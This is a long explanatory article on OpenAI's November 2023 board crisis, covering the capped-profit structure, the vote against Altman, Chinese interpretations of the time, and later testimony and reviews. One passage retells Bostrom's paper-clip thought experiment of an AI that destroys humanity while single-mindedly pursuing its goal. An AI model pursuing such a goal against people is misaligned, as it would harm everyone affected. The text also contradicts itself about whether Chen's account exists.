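# Chen Yongwei's account of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

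## OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

Chen Yongwei (陈永伟), who shares his name with a materials chemist, is a Chinese writer on the digital economy. Huang (2022), in *Competition Policy and Regulation in China's Digital Economy*, cites his January 2022 article in the *Economic Observer* (经济观察报), a Chinese business newspaper. An account attributed to him and meant for Chinese readers describes the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

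OpenAI is the San Francisco organisation that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often, but OpenAI's board governed a charity that controlled a business worth about $80 billion, and the directors' first duty was to the mission rather than to investors.

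### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, legally named OpenAI, Inc., which US tax law classes as a 501(c)(3) charity. A charity can accept donations and earn money, but it has no shareholders, so it cannot raise capital by selling shares. This became a serious handicap for an AI laboratory. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems also used the most computing power, and that keeping up would take billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

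OpenAI's solution, announced in March 2019, was a subsidiary called OpenAI LP that could take investors' money and that OpenAI described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees received something like startup equity, but their returns were capped at a level agreed in advance with each of them. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit parent. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

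An investor who put $10 million into that first round could get back at most $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $3 billion without the cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it would have paid $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. So a first-round investor held something close to a normal stake for any ordinary degree of success, and for many extraordinary ones. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, because it expected that doing so would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

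The provisions that limited investors' control mattered more in November 2023 than the cap on their earnings. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The company's primary fiduciary obligation, or legal duty of loyalty, was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles behind the mission. Everyone who invested or took a stake signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their money. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

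Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

By 2023 the arrangement had more layers. The nonprofit owned and controlled a for-profit company, which in turn controlled the capped-profit company, by then called OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company for employees and other investors owned most of OpenAI Global but did not control it, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. The duty to the mission still applied. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the operating agreement as saying that the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This structure lasted until October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*,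 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns.

Microsoft was by far the largest investor in OpenAI. It put in $1 billion at first, and by 2024 the total had passed $13 billion, according to the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In return it got a claim on future profits but no seat on the nonprofit's board, so it had no vote on who ran the company. It still had some influence, because part of the investment came as credits for computing power, which OpenAI could not do without.

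### Four votes out of six

The nonprofit's board had eight members when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019, and six by November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sutskever also co-led Superalignment, a research programme OpenAI had started that year on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. None of the outside directors held equity in OpenAI.

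The bylaws, which dated from January 2016, allowed a majority of the board to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board also chose the chief executive. It had six members, so removing Altman took four votes. Neither Altman nor Brockman was going to vote for it, so all four of the other directors had to. Without Sutskever, the three outside directors would have been one vote short, the board would have split three to three, and Altman would have stayed.

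The same four people would not have been a majority on the board as it was a little earlier. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had given up their seats before November 2023. With those three still on the board, it would have had nine members, and a majority would have been five.

OpenAI's investors had no part in this procedure. At most startups, the large investors sit on the board, so they hear about a plan to replace the chief executive and can often stop it. OpenAI's directors did not have to consult or even inform Microsoft, which got very little notice.

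### The dismissal and the weekend

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, Altman joined a video call and learned that the board was removing him. He had only minutes' warning. Sutskever gave Brockman the news on a second call within half an hour, and the public announcement followed.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave the reason in a single sentence. After what it called a deliberative review, the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. The board restated the mission and the history of the 2015 nonprofit and the 2019 company, but it gave no example of Altman's lack of candor and made no allegation about dangerous technology, products or money. Its complaint was about oversight. Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about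 a company, and they cannot supervise him if he misleads them. The complaint would be a good reason to dismiss him if true, but nobody outside the boardroom could check it. Staff soon learned from an internal memo, which leaked, that the cause was not malfeasance, but the memo offered no other explanation.

Outsiders offered various explanations for Altman's dismissal. Many thought the board had fired him for putting products and revenue ahead of caution about dangerous AI. Some described the dispute as one between two movements, effective altruism and effective accelerationism. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and some of them prioritise reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible.

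The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee and report to Murati. He quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

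By Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were pushing for it. Thrive had been about to lead a sale of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman back, but then let the deadline pass.

On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati had turned against the board that appointed her and was working to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly turned down the job, as did Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, who refused to discuss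 a possible merger of the two companies. Shear's appointment came late on Sunday evening in California. The DeepLearning.AI briefing *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates it to Sunday, while DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dates it to Monday.

### The staff letter and Altman's return

Microsoft responded within hours, announcing on Monday 20 November that Altman would lead a new AI research team at the company, with Brockman and the three researchers who had resigned. It was also prepared to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff, so employees could now walk out without having to look for a job.

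The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. It was signed by 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 per cent. The signatories included Sutskever, who was still on the board and who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The board kept its legal power after Sutskever changed sides. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four directors left after Altman and Brockman had gone, and the letter had no force under the bylaws. The three could have stayed, kept Shear or replaced him, and gone on controlling the nonprofit and everything under it. But that might have left the company with about 25 employees. The rest would have been doing much the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no profit cap and no Charter, where the nonprofit's directors had no say. A board that took its duty to the mission seriously had to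 weigh that against staying, whatever it thought of Altman.

The letter is weaker evidence about the dispute than the 97 per cent suggests. Staff were ready to make the threat, but their signatures do not show that they had looked into the board's complaint and found it baseless. Many also held stakes that stood to lose most of their value if the company fell apart, and it is hard to refuse to sign a letter once most of one's colleagues have signed it.

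Shear's behaviour is more telling, since the directors had hired him. He announced an investigation into the dismissal, and then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports. So several days into the crisis, the directors had apparently not made their case even to their own chief executive. They may have had a case, but they were asking staff, investors and Shear to take it on trust.

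The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November (Wednesday in Europe and China). Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. In turn, Altman conceded that neither he nor Brockman would return to the board, and he accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Shear, who had been chief executive for two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

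Altman officially returned a week later, on Wednesday 29 November, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. In their messages to staff that day (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*), Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would go back to being chief technology officer and that Sutskever was off the board, with his future at OpenAI still under discussion. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* pointed out that only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Taylor and Summers took charge of the review and in December chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

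The crisis did not change OpenAI's legal structure. The nonprofit still controlled the company, the cap on investors' returns still applied, and the mission still took priority over profit. Microsoft gained a board observer who could follow the directors' discussions but not vote. If the new directors lost confidence in Altman, a majority of them could dismiss him without consulting investors, as the old board had done.

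## Chen's account and other Chinese explanations from the time

Searches in Chinese and English found no article by Chen on the crisis, so his account cannot be described or assessed here. Many other writers explained the crisis to Chinese readers within days, but they disagreed about its cause.

Several Chinese writers called the crisis a *gongdou* (宫斗), or palace fight, a term for the court scheming in Chinese costume dramas. They had little information and relied mostly on American news reports, posts on X and OpenAI's website, so where two of them agree, they may just be repeating the same American report. They also wrote at different times, and anyone writing on 19 November did not know that Altman would be back within three days.

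Fortune China's 22 November report, *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?* ("CEO ousted, staff in revolt, Microsoft steps in: what happened at OpenAI?") (Confino, 2023), was translated from the American magazine. Confino wrote that even technology insiders did not know what the board and Altman had disagreed about, and offered two possible explanations. One was Altman's other businesses. Bloomberg had reported that he was seeking Middle Eastern backers for a company to rival Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and the directors may have seen a conflict of interest. The other was that directors with ties to effective altruism thought he was pushing the technology too fast. Later in the report, Confino was less cautious and traced the dismissal to a year of tension over Altman's drive to commercialise OpenAI's work.

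The first possibility fits the board's announcement better, because directors who suspect their chief executive of building up side businesses have an obvious reason to call him less than candid. Wanting to sell products quickly is something a chief executive can be open about. Most of the Chinese writers nevertheless wrote about the dispute over speed and not the chip company.

### Products against safety

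An unsigned Chinese blog post of 19 November, *OpenAI:效率与安全的艰难抉择* (2023) ("OpenAI: the hard choice between efficiency and safety"), shows how quickly this reading took hold. A day earlier, its author had assumed that investors were behind the dismissal, but now believed that Sutskever and Murati had moved against Altman because they thought new products betrayed the mission of safe AI. The board had published no evidence in that time. The post's main example was the GPT Store, a planned marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. The post casts Murati as one of the plotters, although by 19 November she was working to bring Altman back.

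The fullest Chinese version came out on 27 November in International Finance News (国际金融报), after Altman's return. *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("The ideals and reality behind the turmoil at OpenAI"; Cai, Ma and Qin [蔡, 马 and 秦], 2023) compares Altman with Sutskever. Altman gave speeches, met politicians and backed commercialisation. Sutskever lived quietly and urged caution. He had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and led OpenAI's Superalignment programme with Jan Leike. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the programme a fifth of its computing power over four years. On 6 November, at OpenAI's first developer conference, Altman announced that the GPT Store would open later that month. Eleven days later the board dismissed him. The three journalists called the two sides "commercially radical" and "scientifically conservative", and thought that the commercial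 side now had the upper hand.

All of this makes it likely that the two men disagreed, but it is much weaker evidence that their disagreement caused the dismissal. OpenAI made its promise to Superalignment while Altman was running the company, so he can hardly have opposed safety research as such. Sutskever's change of sides also fits the explanation poorly. Cai and colleagues argued that his regret did not put him in Altman's camp. That may be right, but it means they would have taken his behaviour as support for their explanation whether he stuck with the board or abandoned it. They also passed on rumours that D'Angelo and Toner, who had reportedly clashed with Altman, were the real instigators. If those rumours were true, the contrast between Altman and Sutskever explains less of the dismissal than the space they gave it suggests.

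Two stories in circulation would have made the safety explanation much stronger. Global Times' *World’s focus on crisis at OpenAI shows necessity of stronger global governance* (2023), an English-language commentary by an unnamed reporter at the Chinese newspaper, repeated a Reuters report that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The reporter did not vouch for the letter's importance, and continued "no matter whether it's true or not". The other story appeared in an unsigned Chinese article on the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, written before Altman's return. It cited unnamed reports that on the Thursday morning Sutskever had brought two technical staff to the three outside directors to describe serious safety and stability problems in OpenAI's systems, and that he and the directors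 had then decided to dismiss Altman.

Either story could be true, but the board's conduct counts against both. By Monday nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, and Shear wanted evidence of wrongdoing. If the directors had just heard of a grave danger, they had strong reason to mention it, at least to Shear, yet their public complaint was still about candour. Confidentiality might have kept them from giving details, but it would not have kept them from saying that the matter concerned safety.

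### A contest over chips

The most concrete version of the dispute appeared on 19 November on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI*, whose author wrote as a startup investor, described a fight over GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train and run models. While GPUs are answering ChatGPT users' questions, they are not training a new model. In this account, Altman's side wanted more GPUs for ChatGPT and the GPT Store, while Sutskever's side wanted them for GPT-5, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and safety research.

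This explains more than a clash of temperaments does, because it shows why the two men could not each get on with their own work. People who agree that both products and safety research matter still have to decide who gets the chips. The promise to Superalignment made that decision harder, since every GPU counted towards the team's fifth of computing power was one that customers could not use. There were also signs of a real shortage. After the developer conference, Altman paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT because demand had exceeded capacity. A chip shortage is the simpler reading of the pause, though the Coinlive article says it deepened Sutskever's worries about safety.

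Sutskever's plans for the chips also don't fit a simple division between safety and commerce. On this account, he wanted more GPUs to build GPT-5 and agents, which are more powerful AI, so he was not trying to slow the technology down. The quarrel as described here was partly about whether to focus on selling existing models or developing new ones, and someone with no interest in safety could have taken Sutskever's side.

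The evidence is thin, though. Much of the post relies on claims introduced with "it is said". Readers could check only one of its observations, that Sutskever had not reposted anything from OpenAI's account since early October, even about the developer conference. He might have stopped because of a quarrel over chips, but also because of a different quarrel or because he had lost interest in social media. The three outside directors had no research projects that needed GPUs, so Sutskever would have had to persuade them that the allocation of chips was a reason to remove the chief executive. The post does not describe how he did this.

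The author also gave Microsoft a role in the crisis. Microsoft supposedly wanted OpenAI to supply models through programming interfaces so that Microsoft could package them into its own products. OpenAI was instead setting up a marketplace to reach customers directly, which would weaken Microsoft's position. This conflict of interest is plausible. But the author also presented Altman as a founder without enough votes whom outside investors could easily remove, and even mentioned investor representatives on the board. The board had none, and the investors were pressing for Altman's return on the day the post appeared. The author seems to have fitted OpenAI into the usual story of investors ousting a startup founder.

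The post is better on what would happen next. Its author asked how Altman and Sutskever could work in the same company even if Altman came back, and thought OpenAI could not easily do without either. Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike then complained that his safety team had not received enough resources. Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, treated this complaint as the second scene of the palace fight.

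### Effective altruists and their opponents

Chips and products might explain why Sutskever turned against Altman, but he had only one of the four votes. Finance Association, a Chinese financial news service, attributed three of the votes to effective altruism, which it called the "invisible hand" behind the fight. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity, and Toner worked at a research centre that received money from another. Sutskever had no such post, but the service counted him because his public statements matched the movement's worries about AI.

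The article gave readers in China the history they needed to follow this. Effective altruists began to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously around 2014, when the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It turns everything it can reach into paper clips and destroys humanity along the way, without any hostility towards people. In the autumn of 2022 someone, reportedly an employee of Anthropic, sent thousands of paper clips in the shape of OpenAI's logo to OpenAI's office. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic after differences over safety. The article connected the delivery with the news that OpenAI's directors had wanted to merge the two companies.

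Sutskever is the most doubtful name in the count of effective altruists on the board, and without him the movement had two votes. His worry about AI does not make him an effective altruist, since many researchers shared it without belonging to the movement, including Hinton, who had left Google that year to speak more freely about the dangers.

Even with Sutskever, the effective altruist camp had three votes, one short of a majority, so the explanation also has to account for D'Angelo's vote. The article did not connect him with effective altruism. It described the outcome as a complete defeat for the effective altruists, which is fair for McCauley and Toner but leaves out D'Angelo, whose vote they needed and who kept his seat afterwards.

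The article was also partly wrong about effective altruism. It described the movement as friendly to free, open-source and decentralised technology and opposed to for-profit companies. Yet it named among the movement's backers Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX). These men had pledged billions of dollars that came from business. A movement with such backers may well object to rushing out a dangerous product, but it does not oppose profit in general.

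English-language writers were meanwhile calling the other side accelerationists. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* set out the popular version of the crisis, a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists over how fast to approach artificial general intelligence. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to reach the mainstream only with Altman's dismissal and return. Finance Association's article described the opposing camp simply as people who believed in the laws of the market, without using the phrase.

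That description suits Altman better. He had toured the world in the spring of 2023 warning that AI could cause serious harm, which would be unusual for an accelerationist. He had also called effective altruism a flawed movement, but a person can dislike effective altruists without wanting AI developed as fast as possible. The other critics of the movement cited in the article were mostly investors. Vinod Khosla, who had put money into OpenAI, wrote that the directors' belief in effective altruism and its "misapplication" could hold back the benefits of AI. Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator also attacked the movement. These remarks are good evidence of what prominent people in Silicon Valley thought of the directors, but poor evidence of why the directors acted, since none of the three was present for the decision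 and Khosla had money at stake.

Citation Needed dismissed both movements as a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's old impulses. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published in INSEAD Knowledge by the French business school INSEAD, argued that the trouble lay in how OpenAI governed itself. It said many commentaries had personalised and polarised the crisis by sorting the people in it into doomers, accelerationists, altruists and greedy capitalists.

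### A board that investors could not stop

Some Chinese writers had also looked at governance. The Coinlive article divided the people at OpenAI into a "nonprofit faction" and a "profit faction", but it put more weight on the governance structure, and called Altman and Brockman victims of a structure they had helped to build. The investors had no say, and six directors without shares had one vote each. The author thought this arrangement made the board unstable.

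The article cited press reports on what the investors stood to gain. The earliest backers would get their money out first. Microsoft would then receive 75 per cent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. Once profits reached $92 billion, its share would drop to 49 per cent, with the rest going to other investors and employees. At $150 billion, the investors' stakes would pass to the nonprofit parent for nothing. At 75 per cent, OpenAI would need to earn a little over $17 billion, after paying off the earliest backers, for Microsoft to break even. OpenAI was then losing money on revenue of about $1.3 billion a year, so Microsoft was years away from recovering its investment, and until then it depended on directors it had not chosen.

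The directors also decided when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, a power that most of the other accounts left out. Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that came before that point, so a majority of the six-person board could cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from the company's most valuable product. The Coinlive article did not claim that the directors were about to do this, and nothing in the board's announcement suggested it.

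The author's diagnosis of the instability is mistaken, however. Directors at ordinary companies also generally have one vote each and dismiss chief executives, but OpenAI had no shareholders who could replace its directors. This is why Microsoft could do nothing in advance and had to use its money and job offers afterwards. The author also criticised the directors as inexperienced, comparing them unfavourably with early figures such as Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman and noting that McCauley had two unsuccessful startups behind her. A record of building companies is useful in a director whose job is to make a company grow, but these directors had a duty to put the mission ahead of growth. It is less clear that a more typical Silicon Valley board would have carried out that duty better.

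Cai and colleagues, writing a few days later, gave much the same account. They noted that the dismissal announcement opened by identifying OpenAI, Inc. as a 501(c)(3), and argued that its charitable status had made the organisation seem utopian, which won it early support. Altman led the design of the 2019 structure, and in their view he made the crisis possible by giving the board the power it used against him four years later.

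This is true, but the board had that power throughout those four years and used it only in November 2023, so something else has to explain the timing. One possible explanation is a feud among the directors, which the New York Times reported had lasted more than a year and was notably about who should fill the empty seats. The software developer Simon Willison, linking to the report (Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*), called it the first reporting he had seen that offered a glimmer of an explanation. The feud is consistent with the vote, since as long as the directors could not agree on new members, the board stayed at six and four votes were enough. None of the earliest Chinese accounts mentions the feud, and this explanation does not depend on anyone's philosophy. The feud could also have involved a dispute about safety, since directors who disagree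 about safety will want new colleagues who share their view.

The two Chinese accounts judged OpenAI's structure differently. The Coinlive author, who thought Altman was gone, suggested that his work at OpenAI might be complete and hoped that the company's unusual governance would go further and make it a counterweight to the technology giants. Cai and colleagues, who knew Altman was back, saw Microsoft as the likely winner. They admired how Satya Nadella had kept his options open. On the day of the dismissal he promised to keep working with OpenAI, and he later offered Altman a job without opposing his return. They wondered whether Microsoft would now demand a seat on the board, though it settled for an observer.

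### Who should decide

In a commentary published on 23 November, the Global Times reporter was less interested in who had plotted against whom than in who should decide the direction of AI. The reporter accepted that Altman stood for business and Sutskever for safety, but argued that a struggle inside one company should not settle the choice between the two. The reporter reasoned that companies tend to put business first because capital seeks profit and takes risks. OpenAI was free to pick its own leaders, but the direction of AI concerned everyone and should not be left to "capitalists in Silicon Valley and Wall Street". The reporter called for governance by broad consensus, with more attention to developing countries, and recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and talks at the United Nations on a new international institution.

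The first half of this does not depend on Chinese policy. Two days earlier, *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, had similarly argued that a small group of people still controlled AI governance. The crisis supports the point whichever explanation of the dismissal is right. Four people removed the head of the leading AI company without giving a reason that outsiders could check, and then staff and investors, whom the public had not chosen either, reversed the decision.

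The step from there to an international institution is harder to justify. A body that works by broad consensus among governments would be slow, and the reporter did not describe what it could have done about OpenAI in November 2023 or what rules it would have enforced. Nor did the reporter explain why national regulation, which would also take the decision out of a company's hands, would not be enough. The reporter ended by urging Chinese companies such as Baidu to speed up, on the grounds that a more varied industry would suffer less from any one firm's internal chaos. More competitors would make the world less dependent on OpenAI's board, but they would also increase the pressure on every company to release products quickly, a tendency the reporter wanted governments to restrain.

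## What later evidence shows about the causes

Much of the later evidence became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman. Former directors testified under oath, and private emails and text messages were released. This evidence allows a better test of three claims that were common in November 2023: that the board dismissed Altman over safety and the speed of commercialization, that Sutskever acted out of concern for safety, and that a nonprofit board could restrain a company that depended on its investors and staff. Nearly everyone who supplied the evidence had something to gain or lose from it, though their interests differed.

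### Safety and commercial speed

WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, after going through more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including members of the old board. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself. According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale thought that the board's announcement had described its reasons accurately and that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

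If this is right, Altman was not fired for putting products ahead of caution. But OpenAI had an interest in telling customers that its products were not the problem, and the directors in charge of the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as directors to Microsoft's executives, with Taylor to handle the investigation.

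That does not make the review a whitewash, since Altman's allies did not expect Summers to be a compliant investigator. In the same exchange, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called him "so mercurial" and thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to him. The summary's lack of examples is a bigger problem, because readers could not tell what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust or whether it related to safety.

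In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gave examples in an excerpt from her book on Altman. Two concerned a safety committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. As *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

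Hagey's third example was the directors' surprise at learning that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Futurism, one director came across a problem with the fund by chance in the summer of 2023, and the board took months to find out who owned it. Hagey relied on insiders, and insiders who talk to a reporter about a boardroom fight usually favor one side. Sutskever later testified that he had not spoken to her and did not know who had.

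Whether the first two examples amount to a safety dispute depends on what the directors objected to. Safety and candour were arguably the same complaint. The directors could hardly slow down a risky release without knowing which features had passed review, and a chief executive who reports three approvals when there was only one prevents them from doing so. But a director could think all three enhancements harmless and still want to dismiss a chief executive who had misreported the approvals. The Startup Fund gave the directors the same reason for distrust, and it had no bearing on how dangerous a model was.

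The second view fits the directors' testimony better. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was not surprised, but thought it showed that the company's procedures for such decisions were inadequate. In GeekWire's report, they complained that nobody had told them, not that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but admitted he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

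Toner gave a similar explanation at the trial in May 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She has an interest in presenting the decision as ordinary supervision, since critics had called it ideological. But she was the director with the closest professional ties to AI policy, and she could have defended a vote to slow OpenAI down as part of the mission.

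Safety did play a part in the feud over board seats. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi called the safety explanation of the dismissal "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies", but accepted that safety was a motive for Altman's attempt to remove directors. The blogger sympathises with people who worry about AI and so has a reason to clear them of blame. Still, the distinction is useful, because a quarrel about safety may explain why Altman wanted Toner gone but not why she wanted him gone.

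In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker, asking in its title whether Altman could be trusted. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the article in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz argued that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its original commitment to safety and that Altman had repeatedly given safety a low priority. They drew on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI and now runs one of its main competitors. Amodei left years before the crisis, so his notes cannot show why four directors voted as they did in 2023. Even if OpenAI had neglected safety for years, that may not be why the board acted.

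But the investigation does suggest a more modest role for safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that people close to Altman doubted whether he could be trusted to run the company or to lead such a transformative technology. A director could share that doubt without thinking any particular product dangerous. Dishonesty in a chief executive is worse if his company may build something that nobody can undo. Safety would then be a reason the directors cared so much about candour, which is a weaker claim than most commentators made in 2023.

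### Why Sutskever turned against Altman

Sutskever explained his actions under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He began the memo by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had written the memo because the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them.

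The testimony helps explain D'Angelo's vote and the timing of Altman's removal, which the explanations of 2023 left open. Effective altruism could not account for D'Angelo's vote, but if he asked for the screenshots, he was evidently taking the complaints about Altman's honesty seriously. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of directors then left for unrelated reasons, after which four votes were enough to remove Altman.

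"At least a year" means his doubts went back to about November 2022 or earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the rush of products that followed it probably did not start the quarrel, although it may well have made it worse.

The memo raised safety in a section accusing Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, had said about the safety committee. According to Jawbreaker, a podcast that covered Hagey's book, Altman had told colleagues that the legal team thought GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, did not need the committee's review, and OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said so. Sutskever heard the story from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. In the deposition, he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had been for or against it. If Sutskever had mainly feared an unsafe release, he would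 presumably have found out whether the committee had reviewed the model.

Sutskever also did not side with the directors whom commentators placed in the safety camp. He found Toner's article "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board. When the board considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic on the weekend after the dismissal, he was "very unhappy about it", while the others were more open to the idea and Toner seemed the most eager. According to press reports in 2023, Amodei refused to discuss a merger, but Sutskever remembered a call on which Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic leader, expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended after that.

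At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever did connect his complaint with safety. According to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence. He was probably sincere, but his criticism would apply equally to a company whose only goal was to make money, because executives who cannot trust what their boss tells them will do most things badly.

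Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a less flattering explanation in an email to colleagues on 19 November 2023. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails published it in *The fate of civilization is at stake* on 1 February 2026. Scott described two grievances in the email, which *Why Sam Altman was fired* reprints in full. Sutskever's researchers wanted more GPUs and resented how many went to ChatGPT and to the interface through which OpenAI sold its models. Altman had also promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, to lead the main research on new models. Scott thought that Pachocki was solving problems on which Sutskever had made little progress for years, and that Sutskever took this very hard.

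The first grievance closely matches what a Chinese investor had written on Zhihu that same day, based on hearsay. Scott was in a better position to know, because his company supplied the GPUs and Altman kept asking him for more. His email was private, so he was not writing to persuade the public. But he had heard of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did, his employer had billions of dollars at stake in Altman's return, and he described every decision of Altman's as the right one.

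The memo partly supports Chen's account of Pachocki's role. Sutskever complained in it that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him. When asked how Altman had lied, Sutskever said he had told the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. Scott and Sutskever were evidently describing the same rivalry, which Scott blamed on Sutskever's pride and Sutskever blamed on Altman's dishonesty. Both could be right, since a manager who wants to promote one researcher without losing the other is strongly tempted to tell each of them what he wants to hear.

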